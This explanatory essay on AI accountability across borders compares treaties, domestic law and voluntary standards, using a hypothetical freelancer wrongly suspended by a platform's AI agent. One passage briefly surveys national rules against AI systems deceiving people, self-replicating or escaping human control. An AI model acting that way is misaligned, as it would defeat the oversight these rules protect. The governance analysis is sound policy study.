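# Can AI Be Held to a Global Standard of Accountability Without Relying Solely on Enforceable International Law?

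## What accountability means and what international law adds

AI accountability concerns how the companies and governments that build, sell and use AI systems answer for what those systems do. The issue is international because the systems cross borders easily. One company can train a model in one country, another can build a service on it in a second, and the people harmed by its mistakes can live in a third. *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* (Oweke, 2026) gives the example of cancer detection algorithms that were trained on data from patients in high-income countries and misdiagnose patients in the Global South.

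Governments and international bodies have produced a large and uneven collection of AI rules. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. In 2024, the European Union passed a binding AI Act and the Council of Europe opened an AI treaty for signature. No single court has authority over all these rules, and people disagree about how much that matters. Some want treaties with enforcement, while others expect accountability to come mostly from norms on how companies design, document and check their systems, backed by domestic law, markets and public pressure.

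In a hypothetical case, a freelancer in country C finds clients through an online platform run by a company in country B. The platform lets an AI agent, a program that can take actions by itself, decide which accounts to suspend. The agent runs on a model from a company in country A. It wrongly suspends the freelancer's account, and she loses three months' income. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. In AI regulation, the company in A is called the provider of the model, and the company in B is called a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system.

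### A relation between an actor and a forum

"Accountability" is often used as general praise for decent institutions. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a regulator, a court, a customer or an affected public. The actor has to report and explain its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the explanation and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

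One part of accountability can easily exist without the others. If the platform sends the freelancer a line of text saying she breached its terms, she has a little information but no way to contest it. If a support officer hears her out and agrees with her but has no power to reopen the account or pay her anything, her questions have been answered but the platform faces no consequences.

Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates being held to account from merely providing information. Bovens also prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still secure a remedy for the complainant. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Audit offices, for example, expose waste, and parliaments then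 put pressure on ministers. That division of labour is likely to matter a good deal for AI, where the people with the skill to examine a system will often have no power to fine anyone.

Transparency alone fails this test. A platform may publish a yearly count of suspended accounts, but no particular forum has to examine the figure or act on it. Design-level norms, which are requirements on how companies build, document, log or configure a system, have a similar limit. A log of the agent's decision gives a forum something to examine only if the forum is entitled to read it.

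It is fairly clear who is entitled to hold European public officials, Bovens's concern, to account, but not who is entitled to do so for a private company working across borders. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes two models. In the delegation model, the powerful are accountable to those who entrusted them with power, and in the participation model, to those affected by their actions. In a democracy these are more or less the same people, since voters both choose the government and live under it. In the platform's case they are different people. Its shareholders and the authorities of country B gave the company its powers, while the freelancer in country C is only affected by their use. Grant and Keohane observe that shareholders have little reason to object when a firm gains at the expense of outsiders.

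The participation model is hard to apply in world politics because "those affected" has no natural boundary. OPEC's decisions affect everyone who buys petrol, but nobody concludes that every driver deserves a seat at its meetings. Platform work is one of the easier cases because the company has a list of its workers. Identifying everyone whose writing was used to train an AI model would be much harder.

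### Seven mechanisms, one of them legal

Grant and Keohane identify seven accountability mechanisms that already operate in world politics. They had bodies such as the World Bank, Greenpeace and Nike in mind. The last column below extends their scheme to the freelancer's platform.

| Mechanism | Who holds the actor to account | What the actor can lose | A form it could take in the freelancer's case |
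|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation, over subordinates | Career prospects | Managers discipline the team that configured the agent |
| Supervisory | One organisation over another, typically states over an international body | Freedom to act, or office | A regulator in B restricts the platform's use of the agent |
| Fiscal | Funders | Part of a budget | A public fund withholds a grant from the platform |
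| Legal | Courts | Anything from some authority to personal liberty | A court in B or C hears her claim |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Custom, or access to cheap capital | Clients move to a rival platform |
| Peer | Comparable organisations | The cooperation of others | Other platforms shut it out of a joint scheme |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige | Newspapers report a run of wrongful suspensions |

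Only one of the seven mechanisms is legal, and domestic courts provide much of that legal accountability, so enforceable international law is only part of one row. But this count can mislead, because the rows differ greatly in strength. By Grant and Keohane's assessment, firms face supervision and courts at home, in the states that charter them, but only markets and reputation at the global level. These work best on companies with a brand to protect. Nike came under pressure in the late 1990s over its contractors' sweatshops, although it had not necessarily broken any law. A less well-known firm would have felt less pressure. The freelancer may never find out which model the agent runs on, and in that case the company in A has no reputation to lose with her.

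Reputational pressure can also punish the wrong party. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused floating oil storage buoy, in the North Atlantic, alleging that it held 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation. Greenpeace later admitted that its figure was far too high, and an independent marine certification body broadly confirmed Shell's original estimate. Public pressure needs a reliable source to establish the facts, and it does not create one by itself.

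For Grant and Keohane, accountability needs standards, information and sanctions. They expected information to be the easiest to secure across borders, and called sanctions the weak point because only the powerful can impose them. A freelancer lacks that power, and country C may lack it too. The case for international law starts from this difficulty in imposing sanctions.

### Binding, enforceable and domestic

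Lawyers commonly divide norms into hard law, which is legally binding, and soft law, which guides conduct without being legally binding. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) breaks this distinction into three scales. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given third parties, such as courts, to interpret and apply the rule and settle disputes.

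An agreement can score high on one scale and low on another. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property scores high on all three, while the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer bound its parties to mostly vague commitments, and the Montreal Protocol added precise ones two years later. Technical standards, which are agreed written specifications for a product or process, are precise but not obligatory. This suits coordination problems, where each party is happy to follow a rule as long as the others do.

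A vague rule can still be quite hard law if a court has the power to interpret it. American antitrust law forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and judges have spent more than a century working out what the words cover. International rules seldom have such a court, and without one, Abbott and colleagues note, the parties a vague norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. This matters for anyone drafting AI rules, which are full of words like "appropriate".

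The scales help distinguish a binding treaty, an enforceable treaty and a domestic law that applies to foreign companies. People arguing about AI often confuse the three.

A binding treaty places a legal obligation on the states that join it. On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour, adopted one that is very close to the freelancer's case, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention 193. Article 15 obliges states to make platforms explain, in writing and on request, any significant automated decision that harms a worker's access to work. Platforms must also offer a review of suspensions, as appropriate, and states must ensure "appropriate human involvement". According to *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (193)*, a preliminary legal analysis, the text generally covers self-employed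 workers, so being a freelancer would not by itself exclude someone. In *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the adoption as a major step.

The Convention binds only states that ratify it, and it enters into force twelve months after the second ratification, in June 2027 at the earliest. Ratifying states may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where substantial special problems arise. They implement the rest through their own laws, collective agreements and court decisions, and enforce it through national mechanisms. The Convention creates no tribunal and no penalty for states that fail to comply, although the ILO's constitution provides for reporting and for complaints against states. If country C ratifies and country B does not, C must protect the freelancer because she works in its territory. Under the Convention, the law of the place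 of work should preferably govern her terms, unless other rules or agreements provide otherwise. But the company is in country B, so officials in C must find a way to make it comply.

An enforceable treaty adds a procedure for finding that a state has broken its obligation and for attaching consequences to the breach. In world trade law, the usual example, a tribunal rules on the dispute, and if the losing state does not comply, the injured state can withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value. No police force compels the losing state to comply. Abbott and colleagues point out that virtually no international institution would count as law if law required a coercive sovereign, so "enforceable" has to mean less in international law than it does in domestic law.

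Even this stronger kind of treaty would reach the freelancer only indirectly. In general, only an injured state can complain of a breach, and its citizens must first exhaust the remedies available in the state that committed the breach. Companies mostly answer to the laws of the states that have jurisdiction over them. An enforceable AI treaty would therefore normally require country B to regulate its platforms and give country C grounds for complaint if B did not. States can go further if they choose, as they did in the European human rights convention, which lets individuals bring cases against governments.

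Domestic law can reach foreign companies without a treaty. Country C can allow a platform to sell within its borders only if the platform has a proper appeals process. The EU's AI Act similarly places duties on companies that put high-risk systems on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. The reach of such laws depends on whether a company wants access to the market, and a small country has a smaller market to withhold.

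Much of the confusion comes from treating "soft law is not enough" and "we need a treaty" as the same claim. Pasqua argues in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* that only hard law, not ethical charters, can prohibit abusive uses of AI, settle criminal liability or grant remedies to victims. This seems right, but a national parliament can make hard law, and most of the binding rules Pasqua describes are national or European. An argument for a treaty has to identify something that domestic law cannot supply.

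### What a global standard could be

"Global standard" is also ambiguous. It can mean one text that applies everywhere, such as ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how organisations manage AI. Adoption is voluntary, but a firm in Nairobi and a firm in Toronto that adopt it work from the same document.

More often people mean a shared minimum that each country may add to. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, describes Convention 193 as a floor of this sort. The phrase can also mean mutual recognition, in which countries keep their own laws but agree to accept the results of each other's checks, so a platform that has passed a check in country B need not repeat it in country C.

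In the freelancer's case, under a single text, all three countries would require a human to review every suspension within, say, ten days. Under a shared minimum, all three would require human review, and country C could set a two-day deadline. Under mutual recognition, country B might require review before a suspension and country C an appeal afterwards, and each would accept the other's procedure as sufficient. Mutual recognition requires the least agreement on wording and the most trust in foreign inspectors. Showing that the world will never agree on a single text does not rule out agreement on a shared minimum.

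### The two positions

People who favor enforceable international law point to gaps in the current rules. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the United Nations, describes the present principles, summits and regional laws as a patchwork in which every piece has too narrow a scope, too few members, no means of enforcement, or several of these faults. When harm crosses a border, companies and governments have no shared rules for deciding who caused it and who must answer for it. Voluntary commitments are weakest when those who made them have something to gain by breaking them. Domestic law protects people in countries with large markets and capable regulators, while people elsewhere can only hope to benefit too. The United Nations at least lets every country help shape the rules, including the many that use AI systems but develop few. On this view,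 the freelancer's problem is that country C cannot oblige country B to do anything, and only an agreement between states will change that.

Those who doubt that a treaty must come first point to how rules have spread. *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* (Burri, 2022) traces ethical norms from engineers' associations, companies and campaign groups into the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The draft included norms against biased data and in favour of transparency, and international law played only a marginal part. Soft law is also quicker to write and revise, which matters for a technology that changes within months. Pasqua reports that the OECD's policy observatory lists more than 900 national AI policies and initiatives in line with its principles, across more than 80 countries. In the freelancer's case, a rule in country B or a demand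 from the platform's larger clients might have led the platform to require human review before the agent suspended anyone, and she would have lost nothing.

Burri's history only partly supports this second view. It is good evidence that useful norms can form and spread without a treaty, but much weaker evidence that they can work without law, since these norms spread into a binding regulation. Burri also found that the proposal's procedural duties, such as managing risks and keeping technical records, could not easily be traced to the earlier ethics documents. Those are the duties that give a regulator something to inspect. The OECD's tally counts policies, not companies that changed their practices.

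The two camps are closer than they tend to sound. Oweke wants the United Nations to inform domestic strategies as well as to broker treaties, and Pasqua recommends a mixture of soft and hard law. Someone can hold that accountability need not rely solely on enforceable international law and still want several treaties, some of them enforceable. In its weak form, the claim is hardly worth disputing, because even Convention 193 depends on national law for nearly everything it is supposed to achieve. The convention may also have some influence where it does not bind. A set of questions and answers from eTrade for all suggests that governments and platforms can use it as guidance before any ratification. The stronger claim, which is worth arguing about, concerns how much a regime could achieve if no enforceable treaty were ever adopted.

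### The jobs a regime has to do

That depends on which part of the work one has in mind. Any regime that would have helped the freelancer has seven jobs to do, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them:

- Choose a legal form. States must decide whether the standard belongs in a treaty, in domestic law, in a voluntary document or in some combination.
- Write the standard. Somebody has to settle what a fair automated suspension requires, in terms that countries A, B and C can all use.
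- Assign responsibility. The mistake may lie in the model, in the agent or in the platform's instructions, and each company will be inclined to point at another.
- Check. Someone with access and competence has to find out whether the platform does what it promised, preferably before anyone loses an income.
- Attach consequences. A platform that fails the check must stand to lose something it cares about, or one that passes must stand to gain.
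- Give redress. The freelancer needs her account back and three months' money, and a fine that goes to the treasury of country B provides neither.
- Stay current. The platform may replace the model within the year, and a rule that fitted the old agent may fit the new one badly. Writers on regulation call this gap between the speed of a technology and the speed of its rules the pacing problem.

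## Choosing whether a treaty should carry the standard

A government that wants platforms to treat people like the freelancer fairly can pass a law, endorse a voluntary code or try to persuade other governments to sign a treaty. A treaty usually takes the longest and needs the most agreement, so its supporters have to show what it would add.

### The case for a treaty

One argument for a treaty is that it would put competing companies on equal terms. If country B makes its platforms pay people to review suspensions, a rival in a country without that rule has lower costs, and companies in B will complain. A treaty requiring review everywhere would remove that advantage. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* applies this reasoning to companies that make DNA to order, which could receive an order for the genes of a dangerous virus. Rules binding all states would subject these companies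 to the same requirements, while an unregulated supplier anywhere could become a safe haven. The article ranks treaties as the strongest governance tool but concedes that states are unlikely to agree on new obligations in the present political climate.

Safe havens are a bigger concern for some AI systems than for others. One careless DNA supplier can endanger people everywhere, and perhaps one careless developer of a very capable model can too. But a careless platform mostly harms its own workers and customers, so in the freelancer's case the argument for a treaty rests more on costs than on safe havens.

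A treaty can also give a rule more authority than a single government could. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, a paper on the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco control convention, argues that negotiation and ratification make the resulting norms more credible, which helps governments put them into practice. The convention was very valuable to Uruguay when it successfully defended its strict rules on cigarette packets before an arbitration tribunal against a challenge from the tobacco company Philip Morris.

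Uruguay used the tobacco convention in that case as evidence that its own rules were reasonable, and nobody enforced the convention against a state. Even an unenforceable treaty could help Country C in the same way if the platform's owners claimed that a local appeals rule breached an investment agreement.

Oweke's main concern was people whose own governments can do little for them. A small country has little leverage in threatening to close its market, but it can take part in treaty negotiations and hold other parties to what they signed. This helps the freelancer only if the treaty places duties on country B, where the platform is. Ratifying the treaty will not give country C more inspectors or judges unless the treaty also provides money and training.

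The article on tobacco control, however, also identifies two disadvantages of treaties. Negotiations can fail or produce an unworkable treaty, and they are expensive, while any benefits come relatively far in the future. Whether the expense is justified depends partly on how well treaties have worked after states signed them.

### What earlier treaties achieved

Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Canada, led the first attempt to answer that question across the whole field. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the results in 2022 as "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects". Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers, according to Hoffman's summary in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*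 (Democracy Without Borders). Only 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier says in *Do International Treaties Work?* (Nautilus) that the team analysed 53 treaties.

The studies measured very different outcomes, such as child labour and migration, so the team converted the results to a common statistical scale. It then checked whether the pooled effect in each policy area differed from zero. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that only treaties on trade and finance reliably had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. The studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child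 labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to less child labour.

The team also compared four features that negotiators can put into a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. It defined enforcement as the prospect of a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion, that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, but in other areas it was the only one of the four features associated with better results.

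Sceptics of an AI treaty can point out that most kinds of treaty had no measurable effect, and that a treaty to protect people from AI systems looks more like a human rights treaty than a tariff agreement. Supporters of enforceable law can answer that the treaties that failed were those that lacked enforcement. Both readings are fair, and together they weaken the case for a treaty without enforcement, which is the kind that states find easiest to sign. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that such treaties, outside trade and finance, are unlikely to be worth the effort.

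That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. Governments choose which treaties to join, so members and non-members may have differed beforehand. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that a repressive government may sign a human rights treaty for the diplomatic credit. If so, the treaty may not have caused the bad record that follows. The finding on enforcement has the same problem, because states may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. Poirier and Hoffman also allow that some treaties without a visible effect may lack good studies.

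The team compared treaties only with one another, which is the most serious gap for choosing a legal form. A government cannot use the results to judge whether a voluntary standard or a domestic law would have done better than a weak treaty.

Treaties negotiated in smaller groups seemed to do better, and those from economic organisations such as the OECD had measurable effects while those from UN agencies did not. Effects were largest when researchers measured them around the time of signing. Hoffman reports that they were much smaller at ratification and that there were none when a treaty came into force. Hoffman and Poirier think the negotiations themselves may change behaviour by bringing officials and campaigners together under public attention. Another possibility is that governments sign when they are already changing course. Under either explanation, legal force added less than one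 would expect.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* comes closest to being a general AI treaty. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and it let several countries from outside Europe join the negotiations.

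Under nearly every duty in the text, each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" towards some end, such as protecting human rights, keeping AI from undermining elections and courts, providing adequate transparency and oversight, or ensuring accountability for harm. Some duties are more specific. Governments must have measures for managing risk that include documentation, monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use. They must consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. People whose human rights an AI system has violated must have accessible and effective remedies, with enough information to contest a decision and a way to complain to the authorities. But a state must provide remedies only to the extent that its other international obligations already require them, and only in ways consistent with its own legal system.

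The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, including the freelancer's platform, each state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it will do. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three such declarations. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act, for companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU. This appears to exclude systems that European companies sell only abroad. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures.

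Platforms in Norway and Ukraine could therefore face quite different rules even if both countries had ratified the treaty. That weakens the argument from competition, because a treaty that leaves states this much choice does not put companies on equal terms. That choice may well have been needed to get states with different legal traditions to sign.

Governments also wrote exemptions into the convention. A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though it is supposed to conduct them in line with international law and with respect for its democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence, and it does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The security exemption matters most for public accountability, because a government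 can describe much surveillance as a security matter.

The convention creates a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the member governments. Council of Europe rules give each state two years to send the conference its first report on what it has done, and require further reports after that. The conference can discuss problems, recommend interpretations and help settle disputes amicably. Each country must also set up or name an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. States that disagree about what the convention requires must negotiate or choose another peaceful method. No court has automatic jurisdiction, and the convention sets no penalty for a breach. The conference may restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for a serious violation of its basic principles, but this rule does not apply to breaches of the AI duties.

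The convention scores high on obligation and low on precision and delegation, the three scales used by Abbott and colleagues. Its follow-up mechanisms are reporting and oversight, which are close to the features that made no detectable difference in Hoffman's synthesis. This is a reason for modest expectations, but the convention could develop. Its preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues, much as the Montreal Protocol followed the ozone convention.

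The convention is not yet in force because five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch register listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) gives the same number of signatures and calls the EU the first party. Since the EU is not a member state of the Council, four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The convention would take effect at least three months after the last required ratification. If that came in mid-December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

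Some web pages misreport the convention's ratification status. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) says the convention will enter into force on 1 November 2025 after ratification by countries including the United Kingdom, France and Norway. But the Dutch register shows signatures and no ratifications for the United Kingdom and Norway, and does not list France as a separate signatory.

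Country C may find it hard to join even later. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the states that took part in the drafting can sign. Any other state needs an invitation once the convention is in force, and every existing party must consent to it. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed from outside Europe, but no African country has, and Japan and Israel are the only Asian signatories that are not Council of Europe members. The convention currently offers very little to people in countries with weak domestic law, who have the most to gain from a treaty.

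### The United Nations in 2026

Only the United Nations can offer nearly every country a seat, and interest in AI there has grown quickly. At the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI, compared with five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights.

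The Assembly had already agreed by consensus in 2025 to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research on AI's risks and benefits without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Neither can make binding rules, but the panel could give a future treaty or a national regulator a source of facts that no single company or government controls.

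More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars, compares the statements governments made there. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. Neither the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, nor Japan's statement mentioned human rights, although Japan has signed the Council of Europe's convention. Governments repeatedly raised access to the technology, which the scholars see as the subject most likely to produce commitments. A treaty on access could be valuable, but it would do little about the freelancer's suspended account.

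The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that including everyone gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes agreement harder. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on priority areas, which are far short of a treaty text.

At the close of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports calls from participants for shared pools of computing power and for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. The summit's non-binding Call to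 Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

Two days after the summit, the UN reported a much more divided vote. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, had approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes a fairly mild text that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development, and that covers support for the panel and the Dialogue. Russia introduced the draft, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik expected the full Assembly to consider it in December (*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026).

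Seventy-nine countries voted for the draft and 57 against, but the vote does not measure support for a treaty, because the draft creates none and many of the objections concerned procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before proper discussion had taken place. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also called their objections mainly procedural. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Mexico voted for it with reservations, and Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue. Even so, an enforceable treaty for all governments looks unlikely if they divide like this over a text that requires so little of them.

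The American position is the larger obstacle. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Donald Trump, speaking to the General Assembly on 22 September, rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. The United States had signed the Council of Europe's convention two years earlier, under Joe Biden, but signing does not commit a country to ratify. Many of the leading AI companies are American. If country A in the freelancer's case is the United States, the home government of the company that built the model would probably not join a treaty.

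China has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. China suggested the city as its headquarters. The stated aims include coordinating rules and technical standards between countries and helping developing countries build AI capacity. This could attract governments that feel shut out of Western-led groups, and common standards would also be useful. But even an organisation with a binding charter can leave its members free to regulate companies as they please, so a country's membership might not give the freelancer anything to rely on. If China and the United States each gather partners around separate rules, the result may be two regional standards.

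### The precedent of business and human rights

Governments had much the same dispute over multinational companies long before AI. Clothing brands, mining firms and oil companies operated in countries with weak courts, and campaigners wanted international law to hold them to account.

In 2003 a UN body of independent experts approved Norms on the human rights responsibilities of companies. The Norms would have placed duties directly on companies, similar in many respects to those that treaties place on states, and would have required outside monitoring and compensation for victims. Business organisations objected strongly, while many human rights groups supported them. The following year the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose members were governments, declared that the draft had no legal standing and told the experts not to monitor anyone under it.

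In 2005, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed the political scientist John Ruggie to work out how to proceed. Ruggie decided against starting with a treaty, arguing that negotiations would be slow, might distract from measures that could help people sooner, and would leave open how a treaty would be enforced. After six years of research and consultation, he produced the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. The central demand on companies is due diligence, which means looking for harm their business might do, acting to prevent it, and reporting on how they deal with it. The principles create no new obligations in international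 law.

The principles spread anyway. The OECD added a matching chapter to its guidelines for multinationals in the same year. France made due diligence compulsory for its largest companies in 2017, Germany passed a supply chain law in 2021, and the EU adopted a directive in 2024. Burri traced a similar path for AI ethics, from voluntary norms to binding regional law. The principles were not the only cause. The 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people, also did much to persuade French legislators. Such laws can also be weakened. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to exempt most of the companies that the directive would originally have covered.

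Many governments and campaigners never accepted that voluntary principles were enough, particularly for victims, who often still had no court to go to. In June 2014 Ecuador and South Africa persuaded the Human Rights Council to open talks on a binding treaty. The vote was 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, and the United States and the Council's EU members voted against. Negotiators first met in 2015 and had a first draft in 2018. At their eleventh session, in October 2025, they were still arguing over the text. The drafts mostly require states to regulate companies and open their courts to victims, so even a finished treaty would work through domestic law.

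Ruggie's approach clearly did better on speed and reach. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Guiding Principles required less of everyone and so were easier to accept. It is also impossible to know how companies would have responded to them without the prospect of stricter rules. The episode does show that a regime can begin without a treaty and produce binding duties in some important markets within a decade. It gives little reason to hope that such a regime will help victims where those duties do not apply.

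In both the 2014 and 2026 votes, developing countries provided much of the support for a larger UN role, and the governments of rich countries with many multinational companies provided much of the opposition. An accountability treaty most needs the signatures of those rich countries.

### Deciding whether a treaty is worth its cost

Someone designing an AI regime can use the questions below to decide whether to seek a treaty. The first two matter most, because good answers to the others will rarely justify a treaty that would add nothing to domestic law or that key states will not join.

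1. Is there something that domestic law cannot supply? Country C can make fair appeals a condition of doing business there. It cannot order country B to inspect the platform's head office, and a treaty could.
2. Will the right states join? For the freelancer these are B, where the platform is, and perhaps A, where the model's provider is. Fifty ratifications from countries without large AI companies would help her less than one from B.
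3. Will governments accept a consequence for breaking the rules? If they will not, the treaty needs some other purpose, such as helping a small country to defend its own laws before a tribunal. A declaration may serve equally well and cost less.
4. Does the text settle what private companies must do? If each state can choose its own method, companies will not compete on equal terms, and anyone who wanted a treaty for that reason should look again.
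5. Could a smaller group begin? A few governments with similar laws can agree on more than 190 can. They should decide at the outset how others may join, or people in countries like C will be left with rules that they had no part in making.
6. Can the technical details go somewhere else? An amendment to the Council of Europe's convention needs the acceptance of every party, which is far too slow for rules about products that change every few months. A treaty can contain the lasting duties and leave the details to a standard that is easier to revise.
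7. What will protect people during the negotiations? The business and human rights talks have lasted more than a decade. A government that postpones its own law until a treaty is ready may leave the freelancer without protection for as long.

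## Writing a standard that can be used in many countries

A treaty or a law can require platforms to treat suspended workers fairly. Someone still has to define "fairly" precisely enough that inspectors in different countries would reach the same verdict on the same platform. Technical committees with many company employees on them do much of that drafting, outside parliaments and treaty conferences.

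### From a principle to a test

Many drafters start from the OECD's AI principles. Under these principles, the people and organisations that develop or run AI systems should be accountable for the proper working of those systems, according to their roles. They should also ensure traceability by keeping records of data, processes and decisions that let someone work out afterwards what a system did. The freelancer's platform could sincerely endorse these principles without changing anything it does, because they do not specify which records it must keep or who may read them.

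The G7's 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct is more specific. It calls on developers to assess and reduce risks before and after release, keep their technical documentation up to date and publish their policies for managing risk. Some companies report publicly on how they do this. But the G7 wrote the code for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, so it covers the model's provider in country A but probably not the platform in country B, which only uses the model.

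ISO/IEC 42001 can cover both companies, since any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt it. Adopters must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit themselves and have senior managers review the results. The standard also lists controls, such as keeping event logs while a system is in use. Each organisation decides which controls apply and must justify leaving any out. An auditor can check whether the platform keeps logs, but hospitals and banks use the same standard, so it does not specify what the log of a suspended account should contain.

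Someone has to write that last step for platforms. A clause might read:

> For every automated suspension, the platform shall record the rule it applied, the evidence it used and the versions of the agent and the model. It shall send the worker its reasons in writing within 24 hours. If the worker appeals, an employee with the power to restore the account shall decide the appeal within ten days.

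An auditor can draw 200 suspensions at random, look for each item and compare the dates. Two auditors working separately should get similar results, which would be unlikely if they had only the word "accountable" to apply. The clause also settles questions that the principle left open, such as how long an appeal can take. The platform might have preferred thirty days, and the freelancer might have preferred two because they have rent to pay.

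Governments write very different rules even when they worry about the same thing. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found four versions of a rule against AI systems escaping human control. Ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales limits self-replication and requires a real-time kill switch. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable. An auditor could test a kill switch quickly but could hardly confirm that a system will never deceive anyone.

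### Well-run organisations and well-behaved products

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, which covers how an organisation runs itself, whereas a product standard covers how a system behaves or how to test it. The law review article *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) reports that the joint committee of ISO and the IEC, its electrical counterpart, has issued dozens of AI standards since 2017, mostly on management, basic concepts and terminology.

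A platform can meet a management standard with a sensible policy, a trained team and complete logs, and still run an agent that makes thousands of wrongful suspensions. Good management makes it more likely that someone notices the errors. But the certificate is no evidence that the agent is accurate, because a platform can earn one without anyone testing the agent's decisions.

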